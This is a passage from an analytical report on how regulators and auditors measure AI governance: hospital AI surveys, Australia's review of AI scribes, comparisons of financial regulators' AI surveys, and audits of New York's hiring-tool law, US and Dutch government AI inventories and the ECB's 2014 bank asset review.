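Local evaluation matters because a model that works well where its developers trained it can work badly elsewhere. Suppose a model learned to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, partly from how often doctors order a certain blood test. At a hospital where doctors order the test for almost everyone, the model will raise too many alarms, and nurses may start to ignore them. The hospital could not learn this from the maker's own accuracy figures. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals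 don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes local testing as essential for confirming that a model is safe and effective. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* calls the shortage of it a notable gap.

Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models and at those that used models to predict risks for inpatients. Both results are plausible, since a hospital that builds a model has the data and staff to test it, and a wrong prediction is easier to notice when the patient is in the hospital than at home. But hospitals that buy their models need an independent check more, because they know less about how the models work.

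### Generative AI arrived before the figures on its evaluation

The 2025 edition ran from April to October and had a slightly higher response rate, 55%. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes.

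Predictive AI use may not have declined from 71% in 2024 to 69%, because the 2025 analysis measured it differently. That analysis counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, which lowers the figure, whereas the earlier one left them out. The 2025 analysis also included AI that runs outside the record system, which raises the figure.

Generative AI spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. If every hospital had followed its plan and no others had adopted it, the total would have been about 56%. The 77% figure includes tools outside the record system, so the closer comparison is the 61% of hospitals that had generative AI inside it, which is nearly double the 2024 share.

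In 2024, hospitals that thoroughly evaluated their predictive AI locally were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. They may have wanted to work out how to test it first. Many of the earliest adopters were therefore hospitals with weaker checks, which would concern regulators. The size of the lag between use and controls is still unknown, because the 2025 study gave no figures on how hospitals evaluate generative AI.

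Small remote hospitals are a particular concern. In 2024, 47% of critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from the next hospital, evaluated all or most of their predictive models after launch, compared with 61% of other hospitals. After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that a year later these hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but found no clear difference for generative AI. Critical access hospitals seem to have adopted generative AI about as readily as bigger hospitals, but with less practice at checking predictive AI.

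The American Hospital Association (2026) survey may produce better figures, because its questionnaire asks separately what share of generative AI tools the hospital has evaluated for accuracy, for bias and after launch. It also asks about AI agents, how many tools the hospital has development and testing information for, and whether the head of IT reviewed the answers. One weakness is its example of accuracy, "usefulness of generated text", since a doctor may find a draft note very useful even if it records an allergy the patient doesn't have.

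Results from both the 2024 and 2025 editions appeared about a year after the survey ended. If the 2026 edition keeps to that schedule, the first national figures on how hospitals check generative AI will appear in late 2027, two years after most hospitals had started using it.

### Australia's review of AI scribes

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has come closest to a thematic review. It began by examining whether existing legislation suited AI, in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The TGA's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026) lists the responses to the consultation for that report: 14 targeted workshops with 305 participants, 53 formal responses and more than 2,300 individual comments. The consultation led to 14 findings.

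A consultation like this can find problems but can't measure them well, because its participants are self-selected. This one found a problem with digital scribes, the Australian term for AI note-taking tools. Suppliers said that their products only summarised patient consultations and so were not medical devices, but users told the TGA that the scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. According to newsGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, the regulator concluded that scribes that do this need approval before sale and that suppliers might be breaking the law.

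The TGA then identified about 100 suppliers of AI scribes and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). Next, it examined the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two probably did not, and the TGA needed more information about the other two.

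At least 67% of the 12 products are therefore likely to be devices, or 83% if both uncertain products turn out to be devices. This isn't an estimate for all 100 suppliers, because popular scribes may have more features than obscure ones. But the popular products matter most for patients, and choosing them meant that the review did not depend on which suppliers chose to answer. Suppliers had reason to hesitate, because the TGA's survey form, *Digital Scribes*, listed stopping supply and removing features among the possible outcomes.

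Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, described wider problems at a conference in August 2026. Duffy said the team had found "a lack of monitoring controls" and little feedback to suppliers on how their products performed in use, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). Duffy did not say how many suppliers lacked monitoring. After 12 months of discussions, the TGA was moving to compliance action against suppliers that had not sought approval for scribes that worked as devices.

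Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, wrote that none of the suppliers had registered its software as a device. That fits Duffy's remarks, although a doctor's blog is weaker evidence than a regulator's count. A missing registration would also not always prove a breach, because some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from registration if it shows how it reached a recommendation and does not analyse information from another medical device. Other device rules still apply to exempt software.

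In 2025, Britain's NHS issued a national priority notification that in effect treated AI scribes as medical devices, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. Such a notice can reach hospitals and clinics quickly and influence what they buy. Unlike the Australian review, it doesn't include a count of products that broke the rules.

### How a scribe becomes a medical device

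A supplier starts by selling software that turns speech into text. Under TGA guidance, whether software is a medical device depends on what its supplier intends it to do, and plain transcription has no medical purpose. The supplier therefore needs no approval, and the TGA has no reason to keep a record of the product.

Doctors like AI scribes because they save typing. A small practice can subscribe to one without a long procurement process, and may think of it as office software. By 2025, industry surveys suggested that nearly half of Australian doctors were using or planning to use a scribe, according to an academic quoted in Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*.

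Then the supplier adds features. One update lets the scribe write summaries, and a later one lets it suggest a diagnosis or a blood test. The later update probably makes the scribe a medical device, because the scribe now influences clinical decisions. But the practice has not bought anything new, so nobody there repeats any checks made at purchase. The supplier may still describe the scribe as an administrative tool, and may sincerely believe it is one. The TGA noted that some suppliers might not have considered the device rules before.

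Problems with AI scribes also rarely reach the regulator through complaints. The TGA had received only a small number by 2025. Patients rarely see the draft note, and doctors can delete a bad suggestion without reporting it, or accept one and may never find out that it was wrong.

If a scribe was suggesting diagnoses when the TGA published its report in July 2025, and still had no approval when Duffy spoke in August 2026, the delay between use and approval was at least 13 months. The full delay would be longer, because the feature existed before the report. At least in Duffy's view, the law did not cause the delay, since the TGA judged the existing rules fit for purpose and planned only refinements.

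### Which check would have found it first

A survey of hospitals could have shown how fast AI scribes were spreading, as the American survey did. It would not have shown that some had become medical devices, because respondents would have ticked "ambient documentation" both for a simple transcriber and for a scribe that proposes treatments. An inspector might have seen a scribe suggest a treatment, but only by watching a consultation at the right moment, and few inspectors know which functions legally make software a medical device.

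Regulators get more accurate answers from suppliers when they ask what a product does. If asked whether the product is a medical device, suppliers are likely to repeat the answer they have been giving all along. A supplier acting in good faith is less likely to answer wrongly when asked, "Does it ever suggest a diagnosis that the clinician did not state?" But 60 of the roughly 100 suppliers did not reply to the TGA's voluntary survey, and only a compulsory request would have got answers from most of them.

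The quickest check would probably have been a short survey of doctors. Suppose a scribe offers an unprompted diagnosis in one appointment in 50. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week would see two such diagnoses a week, and 200 doctors would see about 400. A survey of almost any sample of regular users would have revealed the feature within days of its release. This is roughly what happened in Australia, where the regulator, the TGA, learned of the feature from users' reports in a general consultation on the law. If the TGA had routinely asked doctors about such features, it would not have had to wait for that consultation.

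However, doctors' reports can't settle how the law applies to a product, so the regulator has to examine the software itself, and do so again after major updates. This is manageable when a few products dominate the market, because testing a dozen AI scribes every six months is far easier than inspecting thousands of clinics. A regulator could run the same scripted consultations through each version to see whether it had started to give medical advice.

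Testing the product would not show whether the clinic's own controls work. An approved AI scribe can still invent a symptom, and the patient depends on the doctor to read the draft before signing it. To find out how often doctors do that, someone would have to compare recordings of consultations with the signed notes.

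## Comparing the results across regulators

In 2026, 94% of the British financial firms that completed the regulators' full questionnaire had an AI policy. In Hong Kong, the figure was 50% of the organisations that handled personal data with AI. The gap between these figures is not a reliable measure of how well each group governs AI, because the regulators found their respondents in different ways, asked different questions and counted different things. Most comparisons between the reviews of finance, data protection and health care have at least one of these problems.

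### Nine reviews side by side

The table includes the reviews that reported, in numbers or in words, how many organisations had a written policy or checked their AI after launch. An empty cell means there is no usable figure, usually because nobody asked the question.

| Review | Data from | Published | Sample | Compulsory? | Unit counted | What counted as AI | Written policy | Monitoring or testing after launch |
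|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 2024 | Nov 2024 | 118 firms | Not stated | Firms, use cases | Machines that simulate human intelligence | 82% of AI users | |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | June–July 2026 | Oct 2026 | 196 firms, 105 in full | No | Firms, systems | AI and machine learning, including generative AI and agents | 94% of the 105 | About half of the 105 |
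| ASIC, Australia | Dec 2023 | Oct 2024 | 23 firms likely to use AI | Probably | Firms, use cases | Advanced data analytics and generative AI | About half had updated theirs for AI | "Most" |
| APRA, Australia | Late 2025 | Apr 2026 | Large firms, number not given | Not stated | Firms | Not stated | | "Few" validate continuously |
| US states, health insurers | Not stated | May 2025 | 93 mainly larger insurers | Yes | Insurers | AI and machine learning | | Just over two-thirds test regularly for bias |
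| ICO, recruitment tools | Aug 2023–May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Suppliers, number not given | No | Suppliers, recommendations | Recruitment AI, without generative or biometric tools | Most had a DPIA | No clear record of regular reviews for most DPIAs |
| PCPD, Hong Kong, 2025 | From Feb 2025 | May 2025 | 60 organisations, 24 in these figures | Not stated | Organisations | Not stated | 63% | 46% (regular audits) |
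| PCPD, Hong Kong, 2026 | From Jan 2026 | May 2026 | 60 organisations, 24 in these figures | Not stated | Organisations | Not stated | 50% | 63% (regular audits) |
| US hospital survey | Apr–Sept 2024 | 2025 | 2,253 hospitals | No | Hospitals, by share of models | Predictive AI in health records | | 58% for all or most models |

ASIC's report refers to the "notices" that firms had to answer, so its request was probably compulsory. The table excludes Singapore's review of banks, the FCA's examples of good and poor practice, and the Australian review of AI scribes because none of them included a count of policies or of continuing checks.

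### Policies and continuing checks

In the 2026 British survey, written policies were more common than continuing monitoring by about 44 percentage points. The pattern was similar in the ICO's audits, where most suppliers had written a DPIA but could not show that they reviewed it regularly. The Hong Kong checks of 2025 also fit this pattern, but the difference was only four organisations out of 24.

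A year later the Hong Kong result had reversed, with more organisations reporting regular audits (15) than an AI policy (12). The Australian result also goes against the pattern, because most of the 23 firms ASIC reviewed monitored their models, but about half had updated their risk policies or procedures for AI.

The regulators' different criteria partly explain the results. The British question accepted "policies, principles or standards", so a page of general principles would probably have counted. ASIC looked for documents that dealt with AI specifically. Nearly all the firms it reviewed had policies on related risks such as privacy and data quality, and if ASIC had counted those, policies would have been at least as common as monitoring. It was less strict about monitoring, and counted firms that compared their model's output only with business targets. Whether policies appear more common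 than monitoring can therefore depend on how much a regulator requires of each.

The age of the technology may matter as well. At least 124 of the use cases in operation at the firms ASIC reviewed dated from before 2020. Lenders were often monitoring their credit models long before anyone asked them for an AI policy. With generative AI, a firm can write a policy in a week but may need months to work out how to monitor a chatbot. Generative AI made up 5% of the use cases in operation at ASIC's firms and 56% of the systems in the 2026 British survey. That difference fits this explanation, but two surveys are not enough to confirm it.

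### What counts as AI

ASIC deliberately used a broad definition, arguing that a badly governed model can harm customers even if firms have used the technique for years. Its category of advanced data analytics covers logistic regression, a standard statistical method that many lenders use to predict who will repay.

If ASIC had asked only about generative AI, it would have counted 48 use cases instead of 624. It would also have missed the unmonitored credit-scoring model and the two lagging firms, which had no generative AI.

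The American hospital survey has the opposite limitation, because its question on evaluation after launch covered predictive models, not generative AI. The 58% therefore doesn't show whether hospitals check the software that drafts doctors' notes. The ICO's recruitment audits also left out generative AI. Comparing these results as evidence on "AI controls" means comparing controls on Australian credit models with those on American sepsis predictors and British CV scorers.

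### Firms, systems and denominators

Summaries of regulators' reports can leave out which firms a percentage covers. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary of the 2024 British survey, gave 84% as the share of firms with a person accountable for their AI framework. The Bank and the FCA had calculated that share only among firms that used AI, which were 75% of respondents. If none of the other firms had anyone in that role, the share of all 118 respondents was 63%. Comparing the 84% with another country's figure for all firms could therefore overstate the British share by 21 percentage points.

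Counting firms instead of systems can distort the results much more. Wraight reported that ten firms had 43% of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey, in which about 169 of the 196 respondents used AI. If those ten monitored all their systems and the other 159 monitored none, 6% of the firms that use AI would monitor it, but 43% of systems would be monitored. If instead the 159 monitored all their systems and the ten monitored none, the share of firms would rise to 94%, but the share of systems would rise only to 57%.

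Real firms fall between these extremes, but a regulator that counts firms could still report a large improvement in monitoring while the coverage gap hardly changed. Even in the American hospital survey, which asks about shares of models, a hospital with two models counts as much as one with 50.

### Twelve of ASIC's 23 firms

Twelve of the 23 firms ASIC reviewed (52%) had an AI policy or similar document that dealt with fairness. The figure has no sampling error as a description of those firms, but it would be a very uncertain estimate for all the firms ASIC licenses, even if ASIC had picked the 23 at random.

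Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. They calculate it by a method that, over many random samples, produces a range containing the true share about 95% of the time. The Wilson formula works well for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (12/23), n is the number of firms (23) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. If the sample had been random, the share of all licensed firms with such a policy could easily have been anywhere from about 33% to 71%. For the two of 23 firms whose governance lagged, the formula gives 2% to 27%. For Hong Kong's 12 of 24 organisations with an AI policy in 2026, it gives 31% to 69%, almost the same range as for ASIC's 12 of 23.

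ASIC picked firms likely to use AI, however, so the sample was not random. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, so the true share for all licensed firms could lie outside the interval.

Among all licensed firms, the share with an AI policy is probably below 52%, because firms that use a lot of AI have more reason to write one. The share that lagged is probably below 9%, because a firm could lag on ASIC's test only if it used AI significantly, and ASIC had sought out such firms. It is harder to guess how far below these figures the true shares are.

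Other ways of finding respondents can distort comparisons too. If one regulator publishes results for volunteers, as the ICO did for recruitment suppliers, and another publishes them for firms that worried its supervisors, the first country's firms will probably look better run even if firms in both countries are run equally well.

### The 91 firms outside the full questionnaire

In the 2026 British survey, about half of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, or around 53, reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT. The share for all 196 respondents depends on what one assumes about the other 91:

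| Assumption about the other 91 firms | Share of all 196 with monitoring |
|---|---|
| None of them monitor | 27% |
| A quarter monitor | 39% |
| Half monitor | 50% |
| All of them monitor | 73% |

The share is "about half" for all 196 respondents only if monitoring is as common among the 91 as among the 105, which is probably an optimistic assumption. If it is half as common among the 91, the share falls to 39%.

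About 27 respondents don't use AI and so have nothing to monitor. If all of them are among the 91, the possible range for the 169 firms that do use AI is slightly narrower, at 31% to 69%. None of these ranges accounts for the firms that never responded.

The same treatment makes the policy figure uncertain too. About 99 of the 105 firms had a policy, so the share of all 196 could be anywhere from 51% to 97%. The missing answers leave the level of monitoring in Britain very uncertain, but policies are probably still more common than monitoring. Among the 105, about 46 more firms had policies than had monitoring. For the two to be equally common among all 196, at least 46 of the other 91 firms would need to monitor their AI without having any firm-wide AI policy, principles or standards, which is hard to believe of half the group.

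### The rise from 58% to 86%

Reported AI use in the British surveys rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Some of that rise is surely real, but the questions and the respondents also changed over that period.

The 58% was for machine learning, while the later surveys asked about AI more broadly. The 2024 edition included questions on generative AI for the first time, according to the technology news site Tech Monitor. The 2026 invitation, reproduced by Burges Salmon, mentioned generative AI, agents and foundation models (large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks). A small broker whose only AI is a chatbot subscription for its staff might therefore have answered no in 2022 and yes in 2026.

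Missing responses also make the starting point uncertain. In 2022 the regulators contacted 168 firms and 71 replied. About 41 of those used machine learning. The share among all 168 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 97 firms used it, to 82%, if all of them did.

A change in the mix of sectors could have raised the figure even if no firm had adopted AI. Insurers and international banks made up 37 of the 118 respondents in 2024, and about 95% of them used AI. The overall figure was 75%, so about 66% of the other 81 firms must have used it. If the two groups had been equal in size in the next survey, the overall figure would have risen to 80% with no change in either group's rate of use. To reach 86%, insurers and international banks would have had to make up about 70% of respondents. A change in the mix could therefore account for several points of the increase since 2024, but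 probably not all of it.

Firms' own plans are better evidence that adoption really grew. Tech Monitor reported that another 14% of firms in 2022 and 10% in 2024 expected to start using AI. Adding them to the existing users gives 72% and 85%, close to the 75% and 86% found in the next surveys. The mix of firms that answered changed each time, so the match may be partly coincidence. The Bank and the FCA know which firms answered in both 2024 and 2026, and could settle much of the question by publishing the change in adoption for those firms alone.

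Even a single review can exaggerate growth. ASIC reported that 57% of use cases were under two years old or still in development, and concluded that adoption was accelerating rapidly. But firms didn't list models they had retired. A bank that always runs 50 models, replaces ten of them a year and has ten replacements in development would have 20 running models under two years old. So 30 of its 60 use cases, or 50%, would be recent or in development, even though its use of AI never grows. The firms ASIC reviewed were probably expanding their use of AI, since 14 of the 23 planned to use more, but the 57% is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

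### A survey of all British businesses

The UK government's survey of AI adoption provides an outside benchmark because its organisers tried to represent all businesses instead of relying on volunteers. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reported that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year before. The share was 52% among larger firms. Dwelly, a lettings company, analysed the data and put the share in finance at 39%.

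The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the 2025 edition of the survey, and its report, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), describes the method in detail. Researchers sampled private businesses with at least five employees from a commercial database. They set a target number of interviews for each sector and interviewed more firms in finance, information and communication, and business services because they expected more AI use there. At each firm, they asked for the person in charge of technology and checked that this person knew the subject.

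They then weighted the answers to correct the imbalance they had created. Suppose information and communication firms are 5% of businesses but 20% of interviews, and that 61% of them use AI, compared with 30% of other firms. An unweighted count would put AI use at 36%. Counting each information and communication firm as a quarter of a response, and each other firm as about 1.2 responses, lowers the estimate to 32%, the correct figure for the whole population.

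The survey had about 3,500 interviews, so the sampling error on the 32% is roughly plus or minus two percentage points, and chance can't explain the doubling since 2025. The increase in finance is harder to measure because the 2025 edition combined it with real estate, at 21%. In 2026 the shares were 39% for finance and 45% for real estate, so a combined figure would fall between them, at about twice the 2025 level. This supports the Bank and the FCA's finding that more firms are adopting AI.

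The 39% figure is less than half the regulators' 86%, so it doesn't support their level. Firm size explains some of the difference. If size affects adoption in finance as it does in the whole economy, about 63% of larger financial firms use AI (39 × 52 ÷ 32). That rough estimate leaves a gap of 23 points. For self-selection alone to close it, AI users would have to be about three and a half times as likely as other firms to answer the regulators' survey. It is more plausible that the gap reflects a smaller difference in response rates, combined with the regulators' wide definition of AI and the few months between the two surveys. For example, a broker's head of technology might forget the fraud model in the firm's payment software and tell a telephone interviewer that the firm doesn't use AI, while a bank's model risk team would list every such model for the regulator.

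Other surveys give different figures. Ingham cited research by the insurance broker Simply Business that put AI use among small British businesses at 47%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. These figures could all be right, because the adoption rate measured for British business depends on whom the researchers ask and how.

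The government survey also has limits. DSIT warned that it would miss AI that staff use without permission, because its telephone interviews were with the person in charge of technology. Careful sampling also can't correct for respondents who may not know how much AI their business uses. ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

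The survey also asks about controls, which may be its most useful feature here. In 2025, 84% of businesses using AI said people contributed to or checked its output at least to some extent, 67% reported a significant amount of such involvement, and 2% reported none. These weighted figures are a better guide to ordinary businesses than the regulators' reviews, but they cover people checking output, not monitoring a system over time. The 2026 edition covers AI usage policies as well as human oversight, so a regulator that borrowed its wording could compare the firms it supervises with businesses in general.

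### Results of different ages

The government survey also shows how quickly figures on AI can go out of date. DSIT published its finding of 16% in January 2026, almost nine months after the interviews ended. Interviewers were by then working on the next edition, which found 32%, so the new official statistic was about half the true figure when it was published.

The observation delay in the regulators' reviews ranges from about three months to as much as 15. Comparisons between reviews also have to allow for the different dates of their data. ASIC's figures are two and a half years older than the latest British ones, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference between the roughly half of firms with updated policies in ASIC's review and the 94% with any policy in the British survey. In the 2024 British survey, which is closer in date to ASIC's review, 82% of firms using AI had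 an AI framework or set of principles. Using that figure narrows the difference from about 42 percentage points to about 30, before allowing for the easier British question.

### What the figures are fit for

Regulators can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they run reviews to guide supervision, not to estimate how common something is. ASIC said its purpose was to understand how firms were using AI and handling the risks. The Bank and the FCA presented their survey as evidence about the firms that took part. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Bank's plans, lists the survey alongside closer discussion with firms about AI risks. A supervisor with limited staff gains more from reviewing the 23 firms most likely to have a problem than 23 drawn at random, many of which may hardly use AI.

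This defence is enough when a regulator wants to show that a problem exists. One unmonitored credit model proves that a licensed lender can run one, whatever the sample size. The defence also covers guidance, because the FCA can warn firms against a bad practice without knowing whether five firms follow it or 500. Supervisors can also use individual answers to decide which firms to visit, because they see which ones reported having no monitoring, while the public sees only a percentage.

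Firms can also use the results, with some care. If a bank has no AI policy and nearly all its peers report having one, it has good reason to ask why. Firms that volunteer for these surveys and reviews probably have better controls than average, so the comparison sets a fairly high standard, but that does little harm if the aim is to improve.

The defence doesn't cover claims about a whole industry, rankings of countries or trends over time, and regulators sometimes encourage these. British regulators said in the invitation to their 2026 survey that the answers would help to build "a longer-term picture" of AI use "across the UK financial sector". A voluntary survey whose respondents change is a poor way to estimate use across a whole sector. When the results came out, the regulators cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years. They were right to do so, but it means the survey can't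 yet show how AI use is changing, which was one of the purposes they had given it.

Using the figures to make policy is harder to justify. ASIC drew on its review when it advised the Australian government about compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. Examples of serious failings are a reasonable argument for having some rule. To judge whether the rule is worth its cost, a government also needs to know how many firms would have to change what they do. If 5% of lenders run credit models without monitoring, closer supervision of those lenders may be enough, whereas a general requirement makes more sense if 60% do. ASIC's review of 23 firms can't be used to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

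## Checking organisations' answers against independent inspection

Supervisors can measure the error in unchecked answers by independently re-examining the same organisations. When they rechecked the loans of 130 European banks in 2014, total bad loans rose by 18%. When researchers remeasured pollution at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, they found 59% over the legal limit for dust and soot, compared with the reported 7%. Checks on AI have been less thorough, but auditors in New York, Washington and The Hague have tested some of what organisations and regulators report about it. The errors vary so much that a regulator can't correct the coverage gap firms report by adding a fixed percentage.

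### New York's second look at 32 companies

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion. Each year an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

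In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential breaches concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

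If all 17 were real breaches, the department had found only about 6% of the total. But the Comptroller called them potential breaches, and one company could account for several, so the figures don't show how many of the 32 companies broke the law. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to investigate all the potential breaches, though it may review some.

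The comparison tests the regulator more than the companies. Both teams started from the same published audits, so better access to the companies is unlikely to explain the difference. DLA Piper reported that the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A regulator's report of no breaches can therefore be as unreliable as a company's. This is a reason for caution about the three rounds of checks in Hong Kong, which found no contravention and which no outside auditor appears to have repeated.

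The department waited mainly for complaints, and Mayuga testified that it had not received many. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 information line with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The 32 companies were also among the most visible users of these tools, because the department had found them in publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies that had already published a bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers and students checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to their tools. Under the city's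 rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer may honestly conclude that its tool is just one factor among several, and nobody can check that from the employer's website.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to interview companies, watch demonstrations of their tools and read system documents, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches that doesn't rely on complaints. It has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, so it is now better equipped to look at the 17 potential breaches it had declined to examine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic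 decision-making among the department's early priorities.

### Government lists of AI systems

An estimate of a coverage gap can't be more accurate than the list of systems it is based on, and public auditors have found serious faults in such lists. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies for the 2022 fiscal year in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned use cases, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information.

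| Fault in the inventory | Agencies | Use cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Required details missing | 13 | Not stated |
| Project stage not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
| Research projects that the instructions excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Duplicate entries | 4 | Not stated |
| Entries that were not AI | 2 | At least 15 |

The research projects alone, which the agencies should have left out, made up 22% of the total. GAO compared the entries with the instructions and supporting data. This method finds bad entries much more easily than missing ones, because a chatbot that an agency forgot to list, for example, would have no entry to compare. The inventories could therefore also have omitted systems that belonged in them.

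Errors in the recorded project stages matter most for measuring governance lag, because agencies were using AI in only about 200 of the 1,241 cases. If 100 of those 200 lacked monitoring, the coverage gap would be 50%, but an analyst who divided by the whole inventory would report 8%.

The agencies gave mundane explanations for the errors. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a project stage because none of the permitted answers fitted and the form had no "other" option. The US Agency for International Development said its staff had included research projects by mistake. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to go into use later. A better form and clearer instructions would have prevented many of these errors.

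Agencies were slow to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded in March 2024 with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it. In mid-2024 the recommendations to fix the inventories at Agriculture, Commerce and Energy, among others, were also still open. In July 2025 GAO reported that AI use cases at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect more complete inventories, though AI use was surely growing too.

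The Comptroller audited New York City agencies' use of AI in 2023 and later found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. A city spokesperson replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

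The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch government, compared public bodies' answers about their AI use with the government's public Algorithm Register. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it asked 70 organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. All 70 replied, according to its full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. The register contained only 5% of the 433, or about 22.

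The figure of 433 is also self-reported, because the auditors asked organisations for a list instead of searching for systems, so the true number may be higher. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that some systems don't have to be in the register, so not every missing entry was a breach. But the register included only one in 20 of the systems that the same organisations disclosed to the auditors.

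For more than half the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit also concluded that they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, probably because the European Union's AI Act attaches heavier duties to high-risk ones. DutchNews (2024) reported that Ewout Irrgang of the audit office described "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". Slides on the audit by van Noordt (2024) quote one organisation that had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk before actually classifying them and expected to have to change some labels later, so a count of high-risk systems at that point would have relied on provisional labels.

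In a smaller but more thorough audit two years earlier, the Netherlands Court of Audit inspected nine government algorithms against a framework of requirements and found that six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Nine algorithms can't represent a whole government, but inspection can reveal failures that a list of systems and risk assessments can't, because an organisation can complete a risk assessment for an algorithm that still fails basic requirements.

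In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that progress in registering AI systems was still insufficient and that high-risk uses therefore lacked adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2025).

### Bad loans before and after inspection

Bank supervisors have much better data on how inspection changes self-reported figures. Before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) wanted to know whether their accounts were accurate. Its *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) describes how the ECB and national supervisors checked the assets that 130 banks held on 31 December 2013. Under their own definitions, the banks had €743.1 billion in bad loans and similar exposures.

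The reviewers first applied a common definition of bad debt to every bank. It covered any sizeable debt more than 90 days overdue, and any debt the bank had written down or thought unlikely to be repaid. This raised total bad debt by €54.6 billion, to €797.7 billion. Reviewers then read borrowers' files, decided whether each loan was bad, and applied the error rate they found to the rest of the portfolio. This added €81.3 billion and brought the total to €879.1 billion.

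About 40% of the correction therefore came from applying the ECB's definition and 60% from reviewing the files. Before the review, 28% of banks had used a definition that was looser overall than the ECB's, 57% had matched it and 15% had used a stricter one. A questionnaire with a precise definition could have corrected the errors caused by differing definitions at little cost, but people had to read the files to correct the rest. The wider exercise involved more than 6,000 experts at its height and included analysis of over 119,000 borrowers.

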